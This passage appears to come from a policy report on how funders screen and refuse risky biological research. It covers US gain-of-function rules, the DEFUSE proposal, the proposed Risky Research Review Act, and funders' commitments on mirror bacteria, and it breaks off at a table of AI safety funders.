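The best-known examples concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Much of this work carries little risk, but some is controversial because it could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

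### What a second review adds

Suppose that each of two reviews passes 20% of harmful projects. If their mistakes are independent, both pass only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But reviewers' mistakes tend to overlap. If *p* is the share of harmful projects that each review passes and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the share that passes both is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 12%, three times the figure for independent reviews. A second review therefore helps most when its reviewers have different expertise from the first group and ask a different question.

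The second review will also refuse some good projects. If each review refuses 10% of good projects, two independent reviews together refuse 19%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they refuse 14.5%, because both reviews more often refuse the same projects.

Funders can wrongly refuse fewer good projects by sending only the riskiest-looking projects to the second review. Of 1,000 good projects, 900 would pass the first review. If funders sent all 900 to the second, they would wrongly refuse 90. If they sent only 5% of the 900, they would wrongly refuse four or five.

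The danger is that nobody refers a harmful project for a second review. If funders refer half of the harmful projects that pass the first review, and the reviews are independent, 12% of all harmful projects are still funded, which is as bad as a correlation of 0.5 between the reviews. If funders refer only one in ten, more than 18% are funded, and the second review has hardly any effect.

It also matters whether funders share the second review. The table assumes that an applicant can try ten funders, that each funder refers every project for second review, and that all reviews are independent and have the error rates above. A shared panel decides once, and its decision binds every funder.

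| Arrangement | Harmful projects that get money | Good projects that get money |
|---|---|---|
| No second screening | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Each funder has its own second screening | 34% | over 99.9% |
| All funders share one second screening | 18% | 90% |

A shared panel limits the unilateralist's curse because a harmful project has only one chance to get past it. But if the panel wrongly refuses a safe project, the applicant cannot try another funder, as they could if each funder did its own screening.

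### US screening from 2012 to 2025

In 2012 the US government told its agencies to check the biology they funded for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered certain experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions doing such work with federal money to set up their own review committees. These committees know their laboratories well, but their institutions benefit from the grants.

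In October 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in 2017, when HHS, the US health department, introduced a second screening. Its agencies had to refer proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which could spread widely and cause serious disease and which researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful. A departmental panel then weighed the risks and benefits. Its recommendation was not binding (The Hill, *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*).

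*Research Reviews*, a web page of the HHS office for emergency preparedness (ASPR), lists the outcomes for the only four projects that reached the panel. All four had already passed NIH's scientific merit review. The panel accepted two influenza projects in 2018, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It judged the risky parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, followed the panel's advice every time.

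The screening was slow for the two projects that passed. Both received favourable merit reviews in 2013, but they fell under the 2014 pause and the risky work could not resume until 2019. In the meantime, the researchers spent the money on other experiments.

Four referrals seem few compared with the amount of research on dangerous pathogens. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list between December 2017 and June 2024. But most research on a dangerous pathogen does not make it more dangerous, so these figures don't show that NIH overlooked hundreds of cases.

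Researchers could also avoid the panel by changing their plans. An NIAID committee decided which proposals needed the department's review, and it gave researchers the option of modifying or removing the risky work. Some of the panel's effect may therefore have come from experiments that researchers dropped to avoid a review, which a count of referrals would not include.

The test for referral was also unclear. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised HHS for not defining the phrase. GAO recommended standard terms, but HHS had not adopted them by December 2025.

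Vague terms make it hard to tell whether the screening missed important cases. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel never vetted NIAID-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and argues that it should have. NIH has maintained that the work did not meet the policy's definition. Critics had reason to doubt the funding agency's judgement, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would review it.

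A policy announced in May 2024 would have replaced the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy would have sent more studies to special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

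The government abandoned the 2024 policy almost as soon as it was due to take effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement took more than 14 months. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety staff's views of the policy, also say the government rescinded it soon after introducing it.

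The suspension affected some research that seems unlikely to start a pandemic. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

### The rules in late 2026

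The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. The policy bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

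Research that could produce one of these outcomes needs a second screening. The researcher must first state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and an official at the institution must certify the application. If the project might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the committee and the researcher must also prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

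The agency then sends the project to a single review body that serves the whole federal government. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases. Its members must include experts in biosafety, law enforcement and ethics as well as microbiology, so they should be less likely to make the same mistakes as ordinary grant reviewers. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

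A single body should also find it easier to recognise a project submitted to several agencies. Agencies considering a potentially dangerous proposal for funding must send the body the researchers' statement about it. However, if an agency rejects a project before the body reviews it, the policy does not require the agency to report the rejection. Unless agencies do so voluntarily, the body will provide a shared second screening but will not have a full record of rejections.

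The policy still relies on researchers to identify risky work, but it makes concealing that work riskier. Agencies must look for projects that researchers have wrongly declared safe, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these declarations each year. If it audited 25%, a researcher who made three false declarations would have a 58% chance of being audited at least once. After a violation, researchers and their institutions can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

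Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, said its implementation could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. If researchers avoid harmless projects because they fear violating the policy, it will cause false refusals that no panel records.

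Lipsitch's uncertainty stems from the policy's definitions. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This gives agencies more guidance than the 2017 rules did, but experts may disagree about what is trivial. They must also distinguish a potential outcome, which leads to a review, from a substantial risk, which leads to a ban. The policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm, so these judgements will arise in much ordinary microbiology.

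The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) raised a different objection, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. ASM warned that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. An ASM official argued for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. The government says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

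How much harm these false refusals would do depends on the value of the research. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. Only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Seven of the eight also said the research could pose safety or security risks.

The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, explains that suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the body and until mid-November to issue the guidance. In early December, ASPR announced on its website that a federally funded research centre would administer the body, but said that further details would come later.

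### Private money and foreign laboratories

The second screening covers only federal funding, so a foundation or company can pay for an experiment that the government refuses to support. Federal policy has generally not covered privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception because it regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of how the work is funded.

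The 2026 policy narrows this gap. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded projects. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that has non-federal funding. This research does not need the government's approval, and the annual report may arrive after an experiment has begun.

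The government strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures, but does not require it. It warns that failing to do so could count against them in later funding applications, though this matters little to a private laboratory that never intends to apply. The government has asked a working group to consider further controls on privately funded research, but acknowledges that stopping all of it would require new legislation.

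The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and for work abroad by listed people and institutions. For other foreign research that could threaten public health or security, the funding agency must assess the risks and decide whether the institution can provide adequate oversight. The country where research takes place remains responsible for work funded by a foreign government or charity.

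Judging another country's oversight is difficult, even when that country is a close ally. GAO used public documents to compare biosafety guidance in the G20 countries. It rated British guidance comparable to US guidance on seven of ten components, somewhat comparable on one and not comparable on two.

### Britain's shared policy

Two public funders in Britain, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) and the Medical Research Council (MRC), share a dual-use policy with the Wellcome Trust, a large private charitable foundation. They published it in 2005 and revised it in 2015. Applicants must consider whether anyone could misuse their research, and the funders ask outside reviewers to look for the same risk. Funding committees have a procedure to follow if anyone raises a concern.

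This approach is cheaper than the American one because it adds questions to the existing review instead of requiring a separate panel for every risky project. It also covers both public and private money, at least among the three funders. However, the same people often judge both merit and risk, so the two judgements are likely to be correlated. A reviewer who is excited by a proposal may play down its dangers.

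The three funders share a policy but make their own decisions. Suppose each passes 12% of harmful projects, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, and their decisions are independent. A harmful project submitted to all three would have a 32% chance of being funded by at least one. Common questions make all three funders more careful, but they don't stop an applicant from submitting the same project to each in turn.

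### The DEFUSE proposal

The most disputed refusal in this field concerns DEFUSE, a proposal for research on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, led the proposal with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March 2018, EcoHealth asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, for $14.2 million.

DARPA refused the proposal that year. The Washington Examiner's *Daszak's coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over 'gain of function' concerns* attributes the decision to concerns that the work involved gain-of-function research and could have endangered local communities. The article draws on documents released in 2021 by DRASTIC, an online group investigating the origin of COVID-19.

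Senator Rand Paul says that other parts of the government knew about DEFUSE before EcoHealth submitted the proposal. In a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024), he wrote that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had presented the project at a DARPA meeting on 30 January 2018. According to Paul, representatives of at least 15 federal agencies knew of it in 2018, but the public did not learn of it until 2021. A second letter from the committee says that the version presented at the meeting listed a scientist at an NIH laboratory as a partner.

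EcoHealth rejected several of Paul's claims as unfounded. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Fifteen agencies were aware of controversial EcoHealth coronavirus research, Rand Paul says*) that DARPA had declined the proposal, that the research was never done, and that EcoHealth had not sought money for it from any other federal agency. The spokesperson also said that the Defense Department would have monitored the work carefully if DARPA had approved it.

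If EcoHealth's account is right, no other federal agency received an application for DEFUSE, so none could have undercut DARPA. DARPA's refusal alone would have been enough to prevent federal funding, and neither sharing it nor adopting a no-undercut rule like the one for export refusals would have changed any federal decision about DEFUSE itself. A federal register also would not have helped a private or foreign funder without access to it.

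A harm flag might have affected decisions about related work. NIH was already funding EcoHealth's research on bat coronaviruses and renewed that grant in 2019. The renewal was a different project from DEFUSE, so a rule limited to essentially identical requests would not have applied. But if NIH had seen a flag from DARPA, it could have asked what worried DARPA's reviewers and whether the concern applied to its own grant, though it might still have renewed the grant.

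Officials at the January meeting could hear about EcoHealth's idea, but DARPA had not yet reviewed or refused the proposal, so attending could not replace such a flag.

DEFUSE also shows the limits of separate second screenings. The HHS panel reviewed only projects that HHS agencies wanted to fund, so it did not cover proposals to DARPA. The Office of Senator Rand Paul (2026) quotes a diary in which Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, wrote that DEFUSE contained material that "could likely require" the HHS panel's review. If he was right, and EcoHealth had submitted the proposal to NIH, NIH should have referred it to the panel. Under the 2026 policy, one review body would serve both DARPA and NIH.

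Paul's main complaint is that none of the agencies disclosed the proposal after the pandemic began. A register would have made the proposal easier for officials to find, but publishing it would have been a separate decision. None of this depends on how COVID-19 began, which remains in dispute.

The government later excluded EcoHealth for other reasons. HHS suspended it from federal funding in May 2024, then excluded it and Daszak for five years in January 2025, citing EcoHealth's management of its NIH grant. HHS found that the organisation had not adequately monitored the Wuhan institute, had submitted a progress report nearly two years late and had not promptly reported experimental results as the grant required. EcoHealth disputed the allegations.

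An exclusion by one US agency normally applies across the federal government, so it has much the same effect as cross-debarment among the development banks. EcoHealth was excluded for breaching grant rules, more than six years after DARPA refused its proposal. A harm flag is weaker evidence than an exclusion, but it could have alerted other agencies much sooner.

### The Risky Research Review Act

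Senator Rand Paul and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, have proposed a board with the power to stop federal funding for dangerous biology. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would establish the board as an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Risky Research Review Act*, the board would have binding authority to permit research, pause it or require changes to it.

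The president would appoint the board's nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. Anyone who had been a federal employee in the previous three years would be ineligible. The table compares the board with the two earlier arrangements.

| | HHS panel from 2017 | Review body in the 2026 policy | Proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders covered | HHS agencies | All federal agencies | All federal agencies |
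| Research covered | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Any harmful biological agent, if one of seven outcomes is possible and could seriously harm society | Risky work with pathogens that the bill lists or describes, or that the board adds |
| Power | Recommendation | Recommendation | Binding decision |
| Privately funded research | Not covered | Annual reports from institutions with federal life sciences money | Not covered |

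Supporters of a second screening want someone other than the funding agency to judge a project's risks. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for moving final approval from NIH to an independent commission free of agency bias and private financial interests. An outside board is less likely to share the funder's enthusiasm for a project, so it should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

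Making the panel's advice binding would not alone have changed much under the 2017 rules, because NIAID followed that advice in all four cases. The greater weakness was that so few projects reached the panel. The proposed board would also rely on agencies to refer projects, but the bill would give agencies and their researchers a stronger reason to comply. Violations could lead to loss of funding, exclusion and discipline for employees, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

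Scientists' objections to the 2026 policy also bear on the bill. The bill defines gain-of-function research as any experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a high-consequence pathogen, and "may" could cover a very wide range of work. The ASM's concern about losing useful research would be more serious if the board could block a project outright, because a good project that the board wrongly refused could not get money from any federal agency.

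The bill's scope is narrower than the 2026 policy's in one respect. It covers named pathogens, such as Ebola and plague, and any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. Tuberculosis is not on the list, so a screening based on the bill would probably have spared many of the projects suspended in 2025. But the board could add pathogens by majority vote, which would let it respond to new dangers and also expand its own authority.

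Keeping the board independent may leave it with less expertise. The bill treats a member's participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, and the board could remove the member from a decision or from the board altogether. Scientists who do this work may be too tolerant of its risks, but they are also the most likely to notice a flaw in a safety plan.

The board would have $30 million a year, according to BillTrack50. That is $100,000 per project if it reviewed 300 projects a year, the upper end of NIH's figure for work on the listed dual-use agents. The caseload could be larger, since other agencies also fund such work and the board would review proposals as well as projects already under way. Even so, the budget would allow much closer scrutiny than an ordinary grant application receives.

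The bill has support from both parties but had not become law at the last recorded action. AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act* reports that a Senate committee approved an earlier version 8 to 1 in September 2024. The current version passed committee 11 to 2 in July 2025, with two Democrats voting against it, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*.

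The bill has awaited a full Senate vote since September 2025. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* still listed no further action in June 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after the previous Congress.

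## Joint review and agreements not to fund

A panel that screens projects for risk usually leaves each funder to decide whether to fund them. Funders can instead decide together, either by having a single body review an application for all of them or by agreeing in advance not to fund a certain kind of work.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

Joint review has been tried on a large scale in medical research in the United States. Clinical trials often recruit patients at many hospitals, and each hospital's institutional review board (IRB) used to review the same study plan. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* summarises complaints that these separate reviews were slow, used up large portions of research grants and could contradict each other. Some findings suggested that repeated review made studies less likely to meet ethical standards.

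In 2014 NIH proposed that a single ethics board review each multi-site study it funded. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on protecting research participants, called such a requirement premature. It pointed out that hospitals also have committees for radiation safety, pharmacy, biosafety and contracts, so the ethics board was probably not the only cause of delay. NIH went ahead, and its policy took effect in 2018. In January 2020 the Common Rule, the research ethics regulation that most federal agencies share, extended the requirement to nearly all federally funded studies with more than one site. According to DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, a planned FDA rule would extend it to most of the remaining multi-site research.

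The gains in speed have been disappointing. In one research network, a single board approved study plans and consent forms faster, but the whole process took longer because each institution still checked conflicts of interest, approved staff changes and carried out audits. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* concludes that many of the expected benefits have not appeared, and that many investigators and ethics offices feel the requirement has moved work around or even added to it. Institutions also lacked systems to test whether studies start sooner, so they can't easily tell how much time or money a single board saves. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* also describes evidence of benefit as scarce.

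Even less is known about the quality of the decisions. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that a board's administrative work is fairly easy to measure, but that boards have struggled to find a meaningful measure of whether they decide well. Nobody can therefore say whether single boards approve more or fewer dangerous studies than separate boards did.

### One decision instead of ten

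In theory, the effect of joint review on safety depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a dangerous study is planned for ten hospitals, and each review board has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If ten boards decide independently, at least one approves the study 89% of the time, but it runs at two hospitals on average. If one board decides for all ten, the study goes ahead 20% of the time, but then it runs at every hospital, so the average is also two.

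For a drug that injures some of the people who take it, joint review in this example would make mistakes less frequent but larger, so it would not reduce the expected number of injuries. But a single laboratory is enough to run an experiment that could start an epidemic, so the risk depends on the chance that anyone approves it. Joint review cuts that chance from 89% to 20%.

Separate boards also produce disagreement, which can be a useful warning. On average, eight of the ten boards in the example would refuse the study. If they shared their reasons, the other two would have good cause to look again. When only one board reviews a study, no other board can catch its mistakes. HHS's *Practical and Ethical Considerations for Single IRB Review* summarises a workshop at which Stephen Rosenfeld, a session moderator, said that single review could make decisions better and more consistent, but might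 also give a few boards responsibility for a large share of research. A blind spot at one of those boards would then affect many studies. To find such blind spots, NIH could send a random sample of approved studies to another board without revealing the earlier decision.

Joint review prevents applicants from shopping for a lenient board only if they can't choose who does the review. Under the Common Rule, the federal agency that supports a study names the board, or the lead institution proposes one for the agency to accept. If the institution proposes a lenient board and the agency accepts it, a study planned for ten hospitals can go ahead at all of them. Before joint review, a lenient hospital board could usually approve the study only for its own hospital.

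### Pooled aid funds

Aid donors can make joint decisions by paying into a common fund. The World Bank has run one for Afghanistan since 2002, with money from more than 30 donors. The bank appraises and supervises projects on the donors' behalf, so recipients avoid dozens of separate appraisals and small donors can use specialists they could not afford themselves. But the donors depend on the bank's checks. In 2018 the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction concluded that the bank needed to improve how it monitored the fund's projects, shared information with donors and measured the effect of their money.

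Members of a pooled fund can still spend their other money as they like. Suppose ten donors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, so the chance that at least one approves it is 40%. If they set up a pooled fund that is just as careful but keep their own budgets too, the applicant has eleven chances, and the figure rises to 43%. The pool prevents undercutting only if the donors also agree not to fund separately any project it has refused because of expected harm.

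### The warning about mirror bacteria

Funders can also agree not to fund a whole kind of research before anyone applies. They have begun to make such commitments about mirror bacteria.

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which all these molecules had the opposite form. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, suggests that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

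Only a few years ago, funders were keen on creating mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to support. Mirror bacteria were among the favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that everyone found the idea exciting and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were present. The NSF awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders also supported work in the field.

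Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for research that helped change scientists' minds about mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt's work on biological risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt took his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would find a flaw in the argument, but none did. A larger group then set out to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and many of its members ended up alarmed, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant.

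In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Science, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature.

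They saw little benefit to weigh against this risk. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a mirror bacterium. If that is right, refusing to fund a safe project would do little harm.

### What funders have promised

The paper in Science recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted", and that funders make clear they would not support it. Because others might still build mirror bacteria step by step, the scientists also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on mirror molecules for other purposes, and wanted much of the research on synthetic cells to continue.

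The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has since announced that it will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism. *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, a Sloan grant record, shows that the foundation also paid for scientists to discuss the threat from such organisms. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit, published a similar refusal in November 2025. In July 2026, the US government's new policy on dangerous biology banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

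British funders have been less strict. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, updated its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* in June 2026. The statement lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of research that could be misused, but it also says that declaring such a risk will not count against an application and that UKRI will fund research with appropriate safeguards and oversight. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires researchers to assess the risks of mirror life but does not rule out funding it.

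| Funder | Position on creating mirror organisms |
|---|---|
| US government | Bans federal funding |
| Sloan Foundation | Will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Will not fund research towards creating them |
| UKRI | May fund research with misuse risks if safeguards are adequate |
| Wellcome | Requires a risk assessment |

The British policies could still allow a project if the applicant convinces reviewers that a mirror bacterium would be safely contained. Adamala and colleagues reject containment as a solution because laboratory accidents happen even in secure facilities, and once a mirror bacterium existed, others could remove its built-in safeguards fairly easily. On this view, assessing projects one at a time is inadequate because the danger extends beyond the project under review.

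A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council, a major public funder, and the president of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. They serve as individuals, so their participation does not commit either institution.

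### Disputes about the line

Much of the argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A working mirror ribosome could produce long mirror proteins for use as drugs, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. Adamala would stop before building one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond current science, and he considers a broad moratorium on early research premature.

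Sebastian Oehm, who co-authored the paper in Science and co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, prefers a margin of safety. He warns in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a slight breach would then be dangerous.

Funders can decide what not to fund based on a project's aim or on what its results would make possible. A rule about aims would allow a mirror ribosome for making drugs, but funders would have to rely on what applicants say they intend. A rule about capabilities would be easier to check but would block more research that is useful. One proposal would limit the mirror DNA that companies may sell, so that a customer could buy a few genes but not something close to a whole genome.

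A vague line between what funders will and won't support could also do harm. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises an expert discussion that Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025. The experts wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and mirror organisms, because a ban on everything called "mirror life" could end valuable work on drugs and materials. Wellcome defines mirror life as covering only organisms, but blurs the distinction by listing research on "mirror molecules" followed by "Mirror Life" in brackets. The NSF still supports research on the components. Its records show a $400,000 award to the University of New Mexico to study how DNA-like molecules of mixed handedness behave in basic biological processes, partly to understand the threat from mirror life.

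Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, puts the threat at "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, though he favours more study.

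The evidence on antibiotics is mixed, since Ireland reports computer simulations in which few existing ones would be effective. In any case, Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody could distribute a new antibiotic to wild plants and animals worldwide. Perrin's evidence on immune responses is harder to dismiss. There is a lack of significant evidence for assessing the threat, according to the proceedings of a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

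Researchers can gather some of that evidence without making a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics might work. Funders can therefore refuse to support the creation of mirror bacteria while paying for research into whether that refusal is justified. Zhu's objection also largely doesn't apply to a narrow agreement, because he defends research on molecules, not the creation of a living organism.

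The commitments have not yet faced a serious test. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes a news report in which Adamala says that virtually everyone in the small field has agreed not to. A promise to refuse applications is easy to keep when nobody is applying, but it may be much harder to keep in 2040 if a leading laboratory offers a plausible safety plan and a rival country seems close to success.

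### Private money for embryo editing

Calls for restraint in editing human embryos do not bind funders. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. US public funders are largely absent from the field because Congress bars federal money for research that destroys embryos. Congress has also repeatedly stopped the FDA from considering trials of heritable editing.

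Private investors have stepped in to fund embryo-editing research. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is using cells to test its method for repairing defective genes. The company hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

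These investors did not break an agreement, because the organisations that called for a moratorium did not control their money. They may believe that the critics are too cautious, since a safe method could spare some children a serious inherited disease. Even so, their decisions are subject to the unilateralist's curse.

### What makes an agreement hold

An agreement is easier to keep when few funders could pay for the work. Suppose each capable funder has a 1% chance of backing a mirror bacterium over the next decade. The chance that at least one does so is 5% with five such funders and 39% with fifty. The number of capable funders will probably grow. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen the range of people who might try.

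An agreement that leaves out some funders can still help, but how much depends on who stays out. If ten funders each have a 5% chance of approving a project, the chance that at least one funds it is 40%. If eight of them promise to refuse, that falls to about 10%. However, funders may stay out because they like the work. If the two outsiders each have a 30% chance of approving the project, the agreement reduces the chance of funding only from 67% to 51%. Embryo editing is closer to this case, because companies can hope to sell the procedure to prospective parents. Mirror bacteria have no obvious customers, so investors have less reason to stay out of an agreement.

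A dangerous project is also less likely to be funded by mistake if it costs more than one funder can pay. Suppose ten careful funders judge a project independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If any one of them can pay for the whole project, it gets money 40% of the time. If it needs three of them, the figure is about 1%. Mirror bacteria would require large investments and major technical advances, but embryo editing uses existing tools, and $30 million from private investors is enough to start a company.

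This protection is weaker if applicants can divide the project into parts. One funder might pay for a mirror ribosome, another for mirror DNA and a third for an ordinary synthetic cell, and none would break a promise not to fund mirror bacteria. Before the warning, the work was already divided in a similar way by accident. Glass told Ornes that chemists had not known how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists had not realised how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. To prevent the final step, funders therefore need to tell each other about grants for the components, as well as recognise an application for the whole organism.

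Acting early helps because people find it easier to give up a plan than a career or a company. By 2024 a few groups had received grants for mirror cells, but the field was still small enough for most of its leading researchers to change their minds together. However, early evidence is thin, so a permanent ban could outlast the reasons for it. To allow for this, Adamala and colleagues say their recommendation stands unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

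In the 1970s, biologists agreed to pause some experiments that moved genes between organisms until they had safety guidelines. They debated the rules at the Asilomar conference centre in California in 1975. In June 1976 NIH, a major funder, issued guidelines for the work it supported, matching safety precautions to the risk of each type of experiment. The pause had to last only a couple of years before these rules replaced it. An agreement on mirror bacteria may have to last for decades, through changes of staff and government at every participating funder.

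## How AI safety funders share information now

AI safety funders mostly ask each other about applicants privately, and some now read applications on shared platforms. They have nothing as formal as the development banks' exclusion agreement or the no-undercut rules in export licensing.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, estimates how much each main funder spends on AI safety. The table gives its figures for nine of them. Many are best guesses, and the forecast for Longview simply doubles its growth in the first half of the year. The staff numbers cover only people who work on AI safety grants.

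| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Not given | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Not given | $100 million | 8 |
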